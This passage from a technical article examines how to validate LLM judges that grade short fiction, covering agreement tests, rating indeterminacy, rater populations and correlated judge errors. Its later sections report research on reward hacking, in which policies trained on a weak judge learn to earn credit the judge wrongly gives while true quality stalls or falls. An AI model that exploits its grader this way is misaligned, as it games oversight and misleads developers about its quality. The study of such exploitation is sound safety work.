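These limits apply to very large samples. With 100 stories, a judge that only just exceeds the limit will usually fail, because the test can't rule out that the judge is below it. Most judges that pass a small test are therefore better than the limits in the table. Using five readers instead of three also helps, because the remaining four are a steadier standard. At p = 0.7 and an allowance of 0.1, the required accuracy rises from 45% to about 52%, just enough to exclude a judge that flips a coin.

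Both teams know about the problem. Calderon and colleagues say that low agreement usually makes the test harder to pass, because noisy ratings produce noisy comparisons. But their simulations show that weak raters can let a judge pass, especially when there are many possible labels and nearly every comparison is a tie. Both effects are possible because disagreement lowers the standard but increases the number of stories needed to show that the judge meets it. Calderon and colleagues advise reporting how well the human raters agree and, if agreement is low, collecting more ratings and using an allowance of at most 0.1.

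Omar and colleagues simulated judges that assigned labels at random. These judges passed the test 62% to 92% of the time when the human alpha was below 0.05, 6% to 12% of the time when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers therefore recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

This rule excludes random judges but still admits weak ones. At an alpha of 0.2, about 72% of readers hold the majority view. By the formula above, a judge could then pass while matching that view on only 59% of stories. It would agree with a randomly chosen reader 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

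The rule also excludes many questions of taste. Omar and colleagues included datasets in which people chose between two items of the same kind, and the human alphas were 0.12 for generated images, 0.12 for web pages, 0.01 for synthetic voices and 0.04 for videos. The alpha for preferences between chatbot answers was higher, at 0.28. A developer whose readers have an alpha of 0.1 on "the story is moving" can't use the test to justify a judge, probably because there isn't much shared opinion for the judge to learn.

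Passing AltRA-Test also shows less than training requires. The test replaces one rating in three, so two people remain on every panel, whereas the judge gives all the marks during training. If the judge favors long sentences, two human raters would dilute that bias, but a policy trained on the judge alone is fully exposed to it. On a contested criterion, even a judge exactly as good as one human reader is a noisy source of rewards.

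The most encouraging results are the 49 of 71 passes in which the judge raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues suggest that using the judge in these cases is better than recruiting another person. That follows if the aim is to recover the majority view. But a judge can raise agreement by siding with the majority on every divided story, even one that splits readers 51 to 49. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the ratings are categories, the best possible judge under their test always sides with the majority. Although the tests use each rater's mark, they still favour a judge that gives only the majority's answer.

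Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version for developers who want to preserve the disagreement. A judge fails this version if it raises agreement too much or if it lowers it. This version needs a much larger sample. In simulations, a judge exactly as accurate as the human raters passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% of the time with 300.

### When a reader could defend either mark

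Both tests also treat each reader's mark as her full judgment. But a reader who finds the boat story's ending ambiguous could defend either answer when asked whether it resolves the conflict. She has to pick one, and the data then look as if she had rejected the other.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) present a framework for this situation, which they call rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, in which the rater must pick exactly one option, from a response set, in which the rater selects every option she considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no criterion, there are two possible forced choices but three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both.

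Suppose 30% of readers accept only yes, 30% accept only no, and 40% accept both. If those 40% all answer no when forced to choose one, 30% of readers say yes. If readers can instead give every answer they accept (a response set), 70% include yes. A developer who counts the criterion as met when at least half of readers say yes would mark it "not met" in the first case and "met" in the second, even though the readers' opinions of the ending are the same.

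We can compare two judges by asking each the same question many times. The first accepts only yes, only no, or both in the same proportions as the readers, and it answers yes when it accepts both. The second never accepts both; it accepts only yes 30% of the time and only no 70% of the time.

| | Readers | First judge | Second judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts only yes | 30% | 30% | 30% |
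| Accepts only no | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Accepts both | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Answers yes when forced to choose | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Includes yes in the response set | 70% | 70% | 30% |

The ranking of the two judges depends on how the developer asked the question. With forced choices, the second judge looks perfect and the first looks wrong. With response sets, the first judge is perfect, while the second rejects a reading that most people accept.

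Guerdan and colleagues describe how a reader's view turns into a recorded mark. Let θ be the shares of readers who would hold each response set after careful thought. Some readers slip, perhaps because they miss a possible reading of the ending, and a table of probabilities **E** describes how often each response set gets recorded as another. A second table, **F**, describes which option readers pick when they are torn. The shares of forced-choice answers are then

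$$O = \mathbf{F}\,(\mathbf{E}\,\theta)$$

If we ignore slips, the forced-choice share for yes in the example is 0.3 + 0.4*f*, where *f* is the share of torn readers who answer yes. It can be anything from 30% to 70%, depending on how torn readers tend to answer when forced to choose, which has nothing to do with how they understand the ending.

The calculation can't be reversed from forced choices alone. If 30% of readers answered yes, the share who would accept yes could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, reaching 100% if everyone who answered no found both answers reasonable. Collecting more forced choices doesn't narrow this range. A developer needs to collect at least some response sets, or add a "maybe" option and instruct readers to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. For a yes-or-no criterion, the "maybe" option records the same information as a response set.

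To simplify their model, Guerdan and colleagues assume that readers don't differ in how they slip or in how they choose when torn. This may fail for fiction, where a generous reader might resolve every doubt in the story's favour and a strict one might do the opposite.

In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge they selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than the one they selected using response sets. (In an earlier version, which covered five judges and only toxicity ratings, the largest gap was 34%.) The effect can therefore be large in practice, but the tasks did not test literary taste, so we don't know how large it would be for stories.

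A defender of forced choice could object that response sets leave out which answer a reader prefers. A reader who accepts both answers may still lean towards one, and a forced choice records that lean, which matters if a developer wants to know what readers prefer. Treating "I could accept this" as equal to "I think this" can also make readers look more tolerant than they are. The framework assumes that response sets are the truth the judge should reproduce, so it doesn't settle this dispute. A form could ask readers to mark every reasonable option and then the one they prefer, but this would add a second question for each criterion.

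### Keeping the whole distribution

Guerdan and colleagues treat how a developer collects ratings and how she combines them for comparison with the judge's as separate choices. Hard aggregation keeps only the most popular option, while soft aggregation keeps the share of raters who chose each option and so preserves the difference between a story with a 51–49 split and one with a 99–1 split.

Soft aggregation requires a measure that compares two distributions. The simplest is the difference between their shares. A judge that gives "met" on every run for both of those stories matches both gold labels, and so does a judge that gives it on 55% of runs for the first story and 95% for the second. But the first judge's shares are off by 49 and 1 percentage points, while the second judge's are off by 4 points on each story.

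A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P_i$ is the share of readers who chose option *i*, and $Q_i$ is the judge's share, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The result is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows fastest when the judge gives little weight to an opinion that many people hold. For the story that splits readers 51 to 49, a judge at 55% scores 0.003 and a judge at 90% scores 0.49. A judge at 100% scores infinity because it assigns zero probability to an answer that 49 readers gave. Developers avoid infinite scores by adding a small amount to every share.

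The choice of measure can change which judge scores better. When everyone rates a story "met", a judge that always gives the majority answer scores perfectly, while a more cautious judge that gives "met" a probability of 85% scores slightly worse under any distributional measure. When raters are evenly split, the cautious judge scores much better on those measures. Even with the same ratings, a developer who cares about correct labels will prefer the first judge, and one who cares about how divided an audience would be may prefer the second.

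Comparing distributions doesn't correct for a bad question, though. In the forced-choice example, the readers' answers are 30% yes and 70% no, and the first judge's are the reverse. The first judge's divergence from the readers is 0.34, while the second judge's is zero. If we accept response sets as the standard, soft aggregation of forced choices still favours the wrong judge.

Distributions also take many more ratings to estimate. If readers are evenly split on a story, a panel of five will divide 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time, which looks like a clear majority. With 20 readers, the observed share differs from the true one by about 9 percentage points on average, so even a judge that predicted the true split exactly would appear to be off by that much. Averaging over many stories makes the comparison between two judges fairer, but a developer who wants to know whether a particular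 story is divisive has to pay for a large panel.

It is also unclear how to obtain the judge's distribution. Guerdan and colleagues estimate it by asking the judge the same question repeatedly, but the spread of answers depends on the model's sampling settings as well as on anything it has learned about readers. A judge that answers "met" on 7 runs out of 10 may be reflecting a divided audience, or it may just be unstable. Asking the judge to predict what share of readers would say "met" avoids this problem, but it tests the judge's forecast of readers rather than its own marking of the story.

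### Whose ratings count

All of these methods start with ratings from a group of people, and the result can depend on who is in the group. Suppose 80% of thriller readers think that the boat story's ending resolves the conflict, but only 30% of poetry readers do. In a panel of 70 thriller readers and 30 poetry readers, 65% say that it does. In a panel of 30 thriller readers and 70 poetry readers, only 45% do. The gold label changes from "met" to "not met", and a judge that passed with the first panel might fail with the second.

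Omar and colleagues simulated two groups that disagreed with each other. A judge that applied the larger group's views usually passed AltRA-Test. When the larger group dominated, a judge that applied the smaller group's views rarely passed, even if it applied them more consistently than the people did.

Omar and colleagues found a milder version of this in real ratings. In one dataset, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Four judges passed the test when panels were drawn from all the raters. The researchers then ran the test separately in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

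These failures were narrow, and a judge that has to pass 13 tests could fail one by chance. The Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did, with an alpha of 0.25 against 0.20 for the whole panel, so the judges had to meet a slightly higher standard. The result is stronger evidence that a pooled test can hide a group's disagreement with a judge than that these three judges misjudge what Latinx raters consider safe.

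Testing by group requires someone to choose the groups. Race and age are natural choices for safety ratings. For fiction, the division that matters might be between people who read for plot and people who read for style, and hardly any dataset records that. Each group also needs enough ratings of its own, and AltRA-Test requires at least three per story.

For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest that a developer could also give more weight to items that a single rater flagged, to raters who are more sensitive or come from a minority, or to particular labels. This makes sense for hate speech, because the one person who objects may be the only one who recognises the insult. It is less clear who deserves extra weight in judging a short story. A novelist may notice more than a casual reader, but if the story is for casual readers, her objections may not matter to them.

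In Guerdan and colleagues' framework, the developer chooses the population of raters, which could be everyone who uses a system in some region, a demographic group, or licensed specialists. The statistics can then estimate how well a judge represents those people, but they can't establish that those were the right people to ask.

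## What can be learned about a judge without human ratings?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer may want to reject bad judges before asking anyone to read a story. She can run the same judgment several times, edit the story or the criterion to see whether the mark changes as it should, or compare judges from different companies. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for an AI coach in dental hygiene, and stresses that it only narrows the list of judges for experts to check.

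Such tests can reject a judge but not approve one. Suppose two judges mark whether the brothers have distinct voices in 100 versions of the boat story, and they differ on 30. On each of those 30, one judge must disagree with the majority of readers. Together they make at least 30 errors, so at least one of them is wrong on 15 or more stories. If they agree on all 100, they could both be right every time or wrong every time, so agreement doesn't set a maximum for the error rate. The same holds for two runs of one judge.

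### Running the judgment again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open-weight judges the same texts and instructions three times. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. The table shows how well the runs agreed (alpha) and how accurate the judges were on the summaries. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

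| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Turning this randomness off makes a judge give the same answer every time, but Haldar and Hockenmaier's results suggest that it didn't make the judges more accurate. The researchers go further and conclude that it hurts accuracy, though the losses are no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

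On the conversations, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time. In the other 38.7% of cases, at least one of the three runs was wrong, whichever verdict was right, so its average error rate was at least 12.9% (38.7% divided by three). Its error rate measured against the human majority was about 28%, more than twice the minimum that repeated runs alone could establish.

A judge can also be very stable without being very good. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing judges and tests three judges on scoring chatbot conversations from 1 to 10. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, changed its verdict between identical runs at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 4% to 5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But Gemma was the least accurate, at about 50%, compared with about 55% for Luna and 59% for DeepSeek.

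In an extreme case from *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality and creativity. If it did so on every run, it would pass any stability test on those stories, but under GRPO it would give the policy nothing to learn from.

### Editing the story or the criterion

A more demanding test is to change the judge's input and predict the effect on its verdict. Hassell and colleagues distinguish invariant changes, which should not affect the verdict, from directional changes, which should move it in a known direction. Swapping the order of two answers is an invariant change. Adding a requirement to the prompt without changing the answer is a directional change, and should lower the score because the answer does not meet the new requirement.

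Judges fail both kinds of test. When Hassell and colleagues reordered the criteria in a rubric without rewording them, 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts changed, compared with 4.0% when they changed nothing. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers.

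Gemma gave the right verdict on about 90% of solutions to school mathematics problems, but detected only 9% to 10% of the directional changes meant to make a solution fail. Detection also depends on which model makes the changes. GPT-5.6 Luna detected 41% of the changes made by Qwen3.8-Max and 55% of those made by Kimi K3, so a judge's low score can partly reflect weak changes.

For fiction, it is hard to say which changes should leave a judge's score the same. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) expect a judge to give a paraphrase the same score as the original. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded paraphrased school essays from 1 to 6, it gave the expected score only 40% of the time (4 essays out of 10), with near misses counted as failures. But a paraphrase changes an essay's style, so a different grade for writing may be correct. If an editor replaced the older brother's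 stock phrases in the boat story with plain synonyms, the change might remove his voice without affecting the plot.

Directional changes are easier to design. A developer could give half of each brother's lines to the other, cut the last page, or add ten clichés. If a judge still marks the voices as distinct after the lines are swapped, it probably isn't using the dialogue. Passing this test would show that the judge detects when distinct voices are missing, but not that it can tell which of two careful stories handles voice better.

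### Predicting the mark from the criterion alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) asked in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* whether a program could predict a judge's marks without seeing the answers. Four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, answered the 5,000 HealthBench conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct marked their answers against the physicians' criteria. Bagaria and colleagues then trained a PubMedBERT classifier to predict the marks from the text of about 43,000 criteria.

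The classifier's balanced accuracy on criteria held back from training was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Raw accuracy would be misleading, because always guessing the more common mark is right 78% to 89% of the time. The classifier also beat chance on about 2,500 criteria from ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions. Words such as "not" and "fails" were more common in criteria the judge marked as not met.

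This may mean that the judge marks by the wording of the criterion instead of reading the answer, but it could also happen because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If answers meet half of the criteria 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a classifier that recognised which criteria were easy could predict a perfect judge's marks with a balanced accuracy of 90%. In the boat-story rubric, anyone could guess that most stories will meet "the brothers sell the boat" and fewer will meet "the premise is original".

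Bagaria and colleagues argue that quirks of the datasets are unlikely to explain the whole result, since the classifier never sees the answers. But difficulty could still be part of the explanation, because the classifier can partly infer from a criterion how hard it is to meet. Training the same classifier on physicians' marks would help, because if those were just as predictable, the predictability would not be a flaw in the judge.

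They recognised the problem and ran two further experiments that are more informative. In the first, Mistral-7B wrote two answers for each of 500 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The same judge then marked both. The table compares its marks on the 493 usable pairs with the marks expected from coin flips.

| Marks for the two answers | Judge | Coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
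| Correct for both | 37.7% | 25% |
| The same mark for both | 44.4% | 50% |
| The wrong way round | 17.8% | 25% |

(The study reports in its text that 39.6% of verdicts stayed the same, but the counts in its table give 44.4%.) The judge marked the criterion as met for 59% of the answers written to meet it and for 40% of those written to violate it. Difficulty can't explain this, because the judge applied the same criterion to both answers in each pair. Faulty answers might explain some of it. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but Mistral-7B is a small model and may have failed to write what they asked for in some of the 17.8% of pairs where the judge marked the criterion as met only for the answer meant to violate it.

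The second experiment kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of 1,000 cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. In nearly all the other cases, the judge marked both versions of the criterion as not met, which can be correct. If a criterion requires two brothers to reconcile and its reversal requires them to part for good, a story with an open ending meets neither. Marking both versions as met would be a clearer contradiction, and the judge did that in only 0.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 3.1% for Llama's.

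The first experiment is therefore good evidence that this judge is unreliable. The classifier's success and the second experiment are weaker evidence. All three used the same small judge, released in 2024.

### Borrowing a test with known answers

A developer with no ratings of her own can test a judge on criteria that other people have checked. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) present RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-checked cases. Each case asks the judge to decide whether a research report or the record of an AI coding session meets one criterion. Two groups labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.81). Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rereading the text.

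The best judges did about as well as the annotators. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. Small judges varied widely. On research reports, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6%, close to guessing, but the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1%. The weak results in the rubric-wording study may therefore reflect the limits of an old small model more than those of judges in general.

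Peng and colleagues also tested two common shortcuts on six judges, using a fifth of the benchmark. One is to check several criteria in a single prompt, which saves money because the judge reads the text only once. On research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), this changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding records, which average 49,000 tokens, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per prompt, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because only about 17% of the coding criteria are unmet, and a fifth of the benchmark would contain about 30 unmet criteria.

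The other shortcut is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority vote. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. On coding, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 4.3 points with five votes and 4.0 with nine, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. Voting favors the answer a judge gives most often, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong and raises it otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5% and a vote of five 4.4%.

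RuVerBench's criteria are much more factual than literary ones. Peng and colleagues removed any criterion that required a subjective preference, so they would probably have excluded "the characters have distinct voices." A score above 90% on RuVerBench therefore isn't evidence that a judge can assess voice, although a judge that can't tell whether a report contains a date is unlikely to assess voice well.

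The lessons about procedure should carry over better. Voting can't correct a mistake that a judge makes consistently, whatever the subject. Checking criteria together may reduce accuracy less for a short story than for a coding record, because the judge has less text to search. Judges mainly erred by accepting partial evidence for a whole criterion or by adding demands that the criterion didn't make, and both errors have obvious equivalents in fiction. A judge might mark the conflict as resolved because the brothers shake hands, or deny that their voices are distinct because neither speaks in dialect.

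### Judges that make the same mistakes

If one judge repeats its mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask judges from other companies. This works to the extent that their errors are independent. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, survey statisticians' formula for the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges count as ten independent judges when the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, but as only one when ρ is 1. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ.

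Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority vote of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges of the same accuracy. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

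The best current models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The ten judges were less accurate despite being more independent. On the same 400 pairs, their majority vote was right 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the three leading models.

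Some of the correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. Suppose three judges are each right 96% of the time, with independent errors, but 5% of the labels are wrong. On most of the mislabelled pairs, all three judges give the right answer and are marked wrong. Each then appears to be about 91% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.51, close to what Hossain and colleagues found. They showed that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affects the correlation for the ten open judges, but those judges make so many errors that wrong labels affect their correlation less.

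In RuVerBench, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both judges made, independent errors would overlap by about 4% on the reports. The errors still occur together more often than they would by chance, but less often than in the preference data. This may be because criteria with a checkable answer leave less room for a shared preference.

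In questions of taste, it is hard to tell a wrong label from a shared bias. Suppose three judges prefer a boat story that explains its moral, while most readers on a panel prefer one that doesn't. The judges share an error by that panel's standard, but another panel might agree with the judges.

Disagreement between judges at least shows a developer where to look, but she may need people to settle it. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), GPT-4o tended to score model-written texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were close to those of two human annotators. Without the annotators, the researchers would have known only that the two judges differed.

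### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose readers give a quiet version of the boat story an average of 7 out of 10, and a version that spells out its moral an average of 6. Each judge's score for a story differs from the readers' average by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, independent of the other judges' errors. Judges in the first panel have no other fault, while those in the second also add 1.5 points when a story states its moral. The table shows how often each panel's average favours the quiet story, as readers do.

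| Judges in the panel | Random error in the average score | Favours the quiet story, no shared bias | Favours the quiet story, shared bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 64% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 79% | 35% |
| 25 | 0.4 | 96% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.2 | over 99% | 4% |

Averaging over *k* judges divides the random error by √*k* but doesn't reduce the 1.5-point bias. Adding judges therefore makes the first panel more accurate, but only makes the second panel's wrong scores more consistent. A bias that raised every story's score by the same amount would cancel out under GRPO, but this one does damage because it favours a particular kind of story.

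Asking one judge many times usually helps even less than adding different judges. Yang and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge. By the formula above, five such votes are worth about 1.04 independent ones.

A developer who saw only the scores couldn't tell the two panels in the table apart. In both, the average becomes steadier as she adds judges, and two separate panels of 100 would nearly always agree on which story is better. The same limit applies to the stronger judges that training studies use as a reference panel. To find the 1.5-point bias, she would have to ask readers, or already suspect it and test for it by adding a moral to stories that lack one. From that test she would learn only that the judges reward a stated moral, and she would still need readers to tell her whether they should.

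## What happens when a model is trained on such a judge's scores?

Developers validate a judge on answers that models have already written, but training moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including by mistake. For example, a bias towards stories with a stated moral may cause few errors in a validation test, because few of the test stories have one. During training, the policy can learn to write such stories every time.

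Suppose a judge picks the better of two stories 80% of the time when neither spells out its moral, but only 40% of the time when at least one does. If pairs of the second kind make up 5% of the validation set, the judge's accuracy there is 78%. If training raises their share to 80% of the pairs the judge compares, its accuracy falls to 48%.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, derive what this does to the policy. Take two answers by the current policy to the same prompt. Let Δ be the difference in their true quality, and *q* the probability that the judge prefers the better one. If each answer's reward is the share of other answers that it beats, a small training step changes the policy's average quality by approximately

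$$\frac{\beta}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where β is the size of the step and E is the average over prompts and pairs. If every pair differs equally in quality, the judge in the example improves the policy while it is right 78% of the time and makes it worse at 48%. Errors on close calls matter less, because |Δ| is small for those pairs. The derivation assumes an idealised update, so it describes the mechanism and can't predict a particular training run.

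### Small differences, noise and bias

GRPO makes the judge's small errors more important. It converts each reward *R* into an advantage, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average reward for a group of answers to one prompt, and σ is the standard deviation, or spread, of those rewards. The table shows two groups of four boat stories.

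| Rewards | Advantages |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | −1.3, −0.4, 0.4, 1.3 |
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 | −1.3, −0.4, 0.4, 1.3 |

Training favours the best story over the worst just as strongly in both groups, although the rewards in the second group differ by only 0.03. As a policy's stories become more alike in quality, more of the differences in reward may come from the judge's errors, and dividing by the spread gives those differences full weight. (Some variants, including the one that Motwani and colleagues use, subtract the average but don't divide.)

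Random errors largely cancel out over a training run, but a consistent bias does not. Such a bias can also be too small to notice in validation. Suppose a judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the judge adds 0.05 whenever a story states its moral. If two stories are otherwise equally good, the one with the moral wins only 57% of the time. A developer who tested 100 such pairs might see anything from 47 to 67 wins, so they could easily miss the bias.

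Over 10,000 pairs, the average benefit of stating a moral is 0.05, give or take about 0.003. Training runs can be much larger. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, each run used about 12,500 prompts, sampled 16 answers per prompt and repeated this five times, for about a million scored answers. Random errors still slow learning, because they increase the spread of scores that GRPO divides by.

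### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a policy exploits its judge in medicine and science. In each domain, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on model-generated rubrics in separate runs, one with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, as a strong judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers but did not influence training.

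Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on about 92% in both domains. In science, most of the weak judge's errors favoured the policy. It wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

The two judges were harder to tell apart when checked against human experts' marks. On macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally, the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored about 80 in both. Members of the panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3. A developer who saw only this comparison might reasonably have chosen the cheaper judge.

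To detect exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. They tested the policy every 25 training steps on 300 prompts per domain. For each criterion, let *N* be 1 if the judge credits it now but did not at the previous test, and let *J* be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With *w* for the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

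$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

For example, if the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

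With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about 25 percentage points.

A rise in the share of new credits that are wrong is better evidence of hacking than the share itself, because a judge that makes random errors will wrongly credit some new criteria at every test, even if the policy exploits nothing. But the share could also rise because real improvement has stopped, so that random errors make up more of the new credits.

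On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

### The judge's three kinds of error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. The table's examples adapt the three main types of error to the boat story.

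| Error | Share | Possible example in the boat story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts only some of them | 36.0% | The brothers must quarrel and make up, but they only quarrel |
| The judge credits something that the answer never states | 34.6% | A brother must say that he is angry, but he only slams a door |
| The judge accepts a related idea or a matching topic | 29.4% | The brothers must regret the sale, but they only grieve for their father |

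The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Better judges therefore seem to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

In fiction, the second type is harder to call an error. A medical answer that never tells the patient to go to hospital shouldn't get credit for implying it, but a good reader of fiction is supposed to infer anger from a slammed door. If a developer made the judge demand explicit statements, the policy would learn to write characters who announce their feelings.

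### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Running three leading models on every test answer is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. It compares how the policy writes from the prompt alone with how it would write if it could see the rubric.

They show the policy both the prompt and the rubric, and sample ten answers for each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write each of these answers with and without the rubric. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

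$$G = \text{average of}\;\left[\,\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\,\right]$$

The gap is negative on average, because the answers are more likely when the policy can see the rubric that shaped them. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. If the policy starts to write answers that merely fool the judge, the gap should stop shrinking.

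In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. With a weak judge, a developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop training.

The comparison only makes sense if the policy writes good answers when given the rubric. It did in medicine, where the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it saw the criteria and 0.25 when it didn't. But relying on this gap assumes that the rubric is a good measure of quality. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges that didn't use the rubric rated the answers worse than before.

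### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

To find this out, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original and trained policies on 500 medical prompts. The three panel models chose the better answer once with the rubric and once without it. On the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the rubric-based judges preferred the trained policy on 86%, and the rubric-free judges preferred the original on 82%. (These figures come from the paper's table of counts. Its text gives 78.4% for the second.)

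The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

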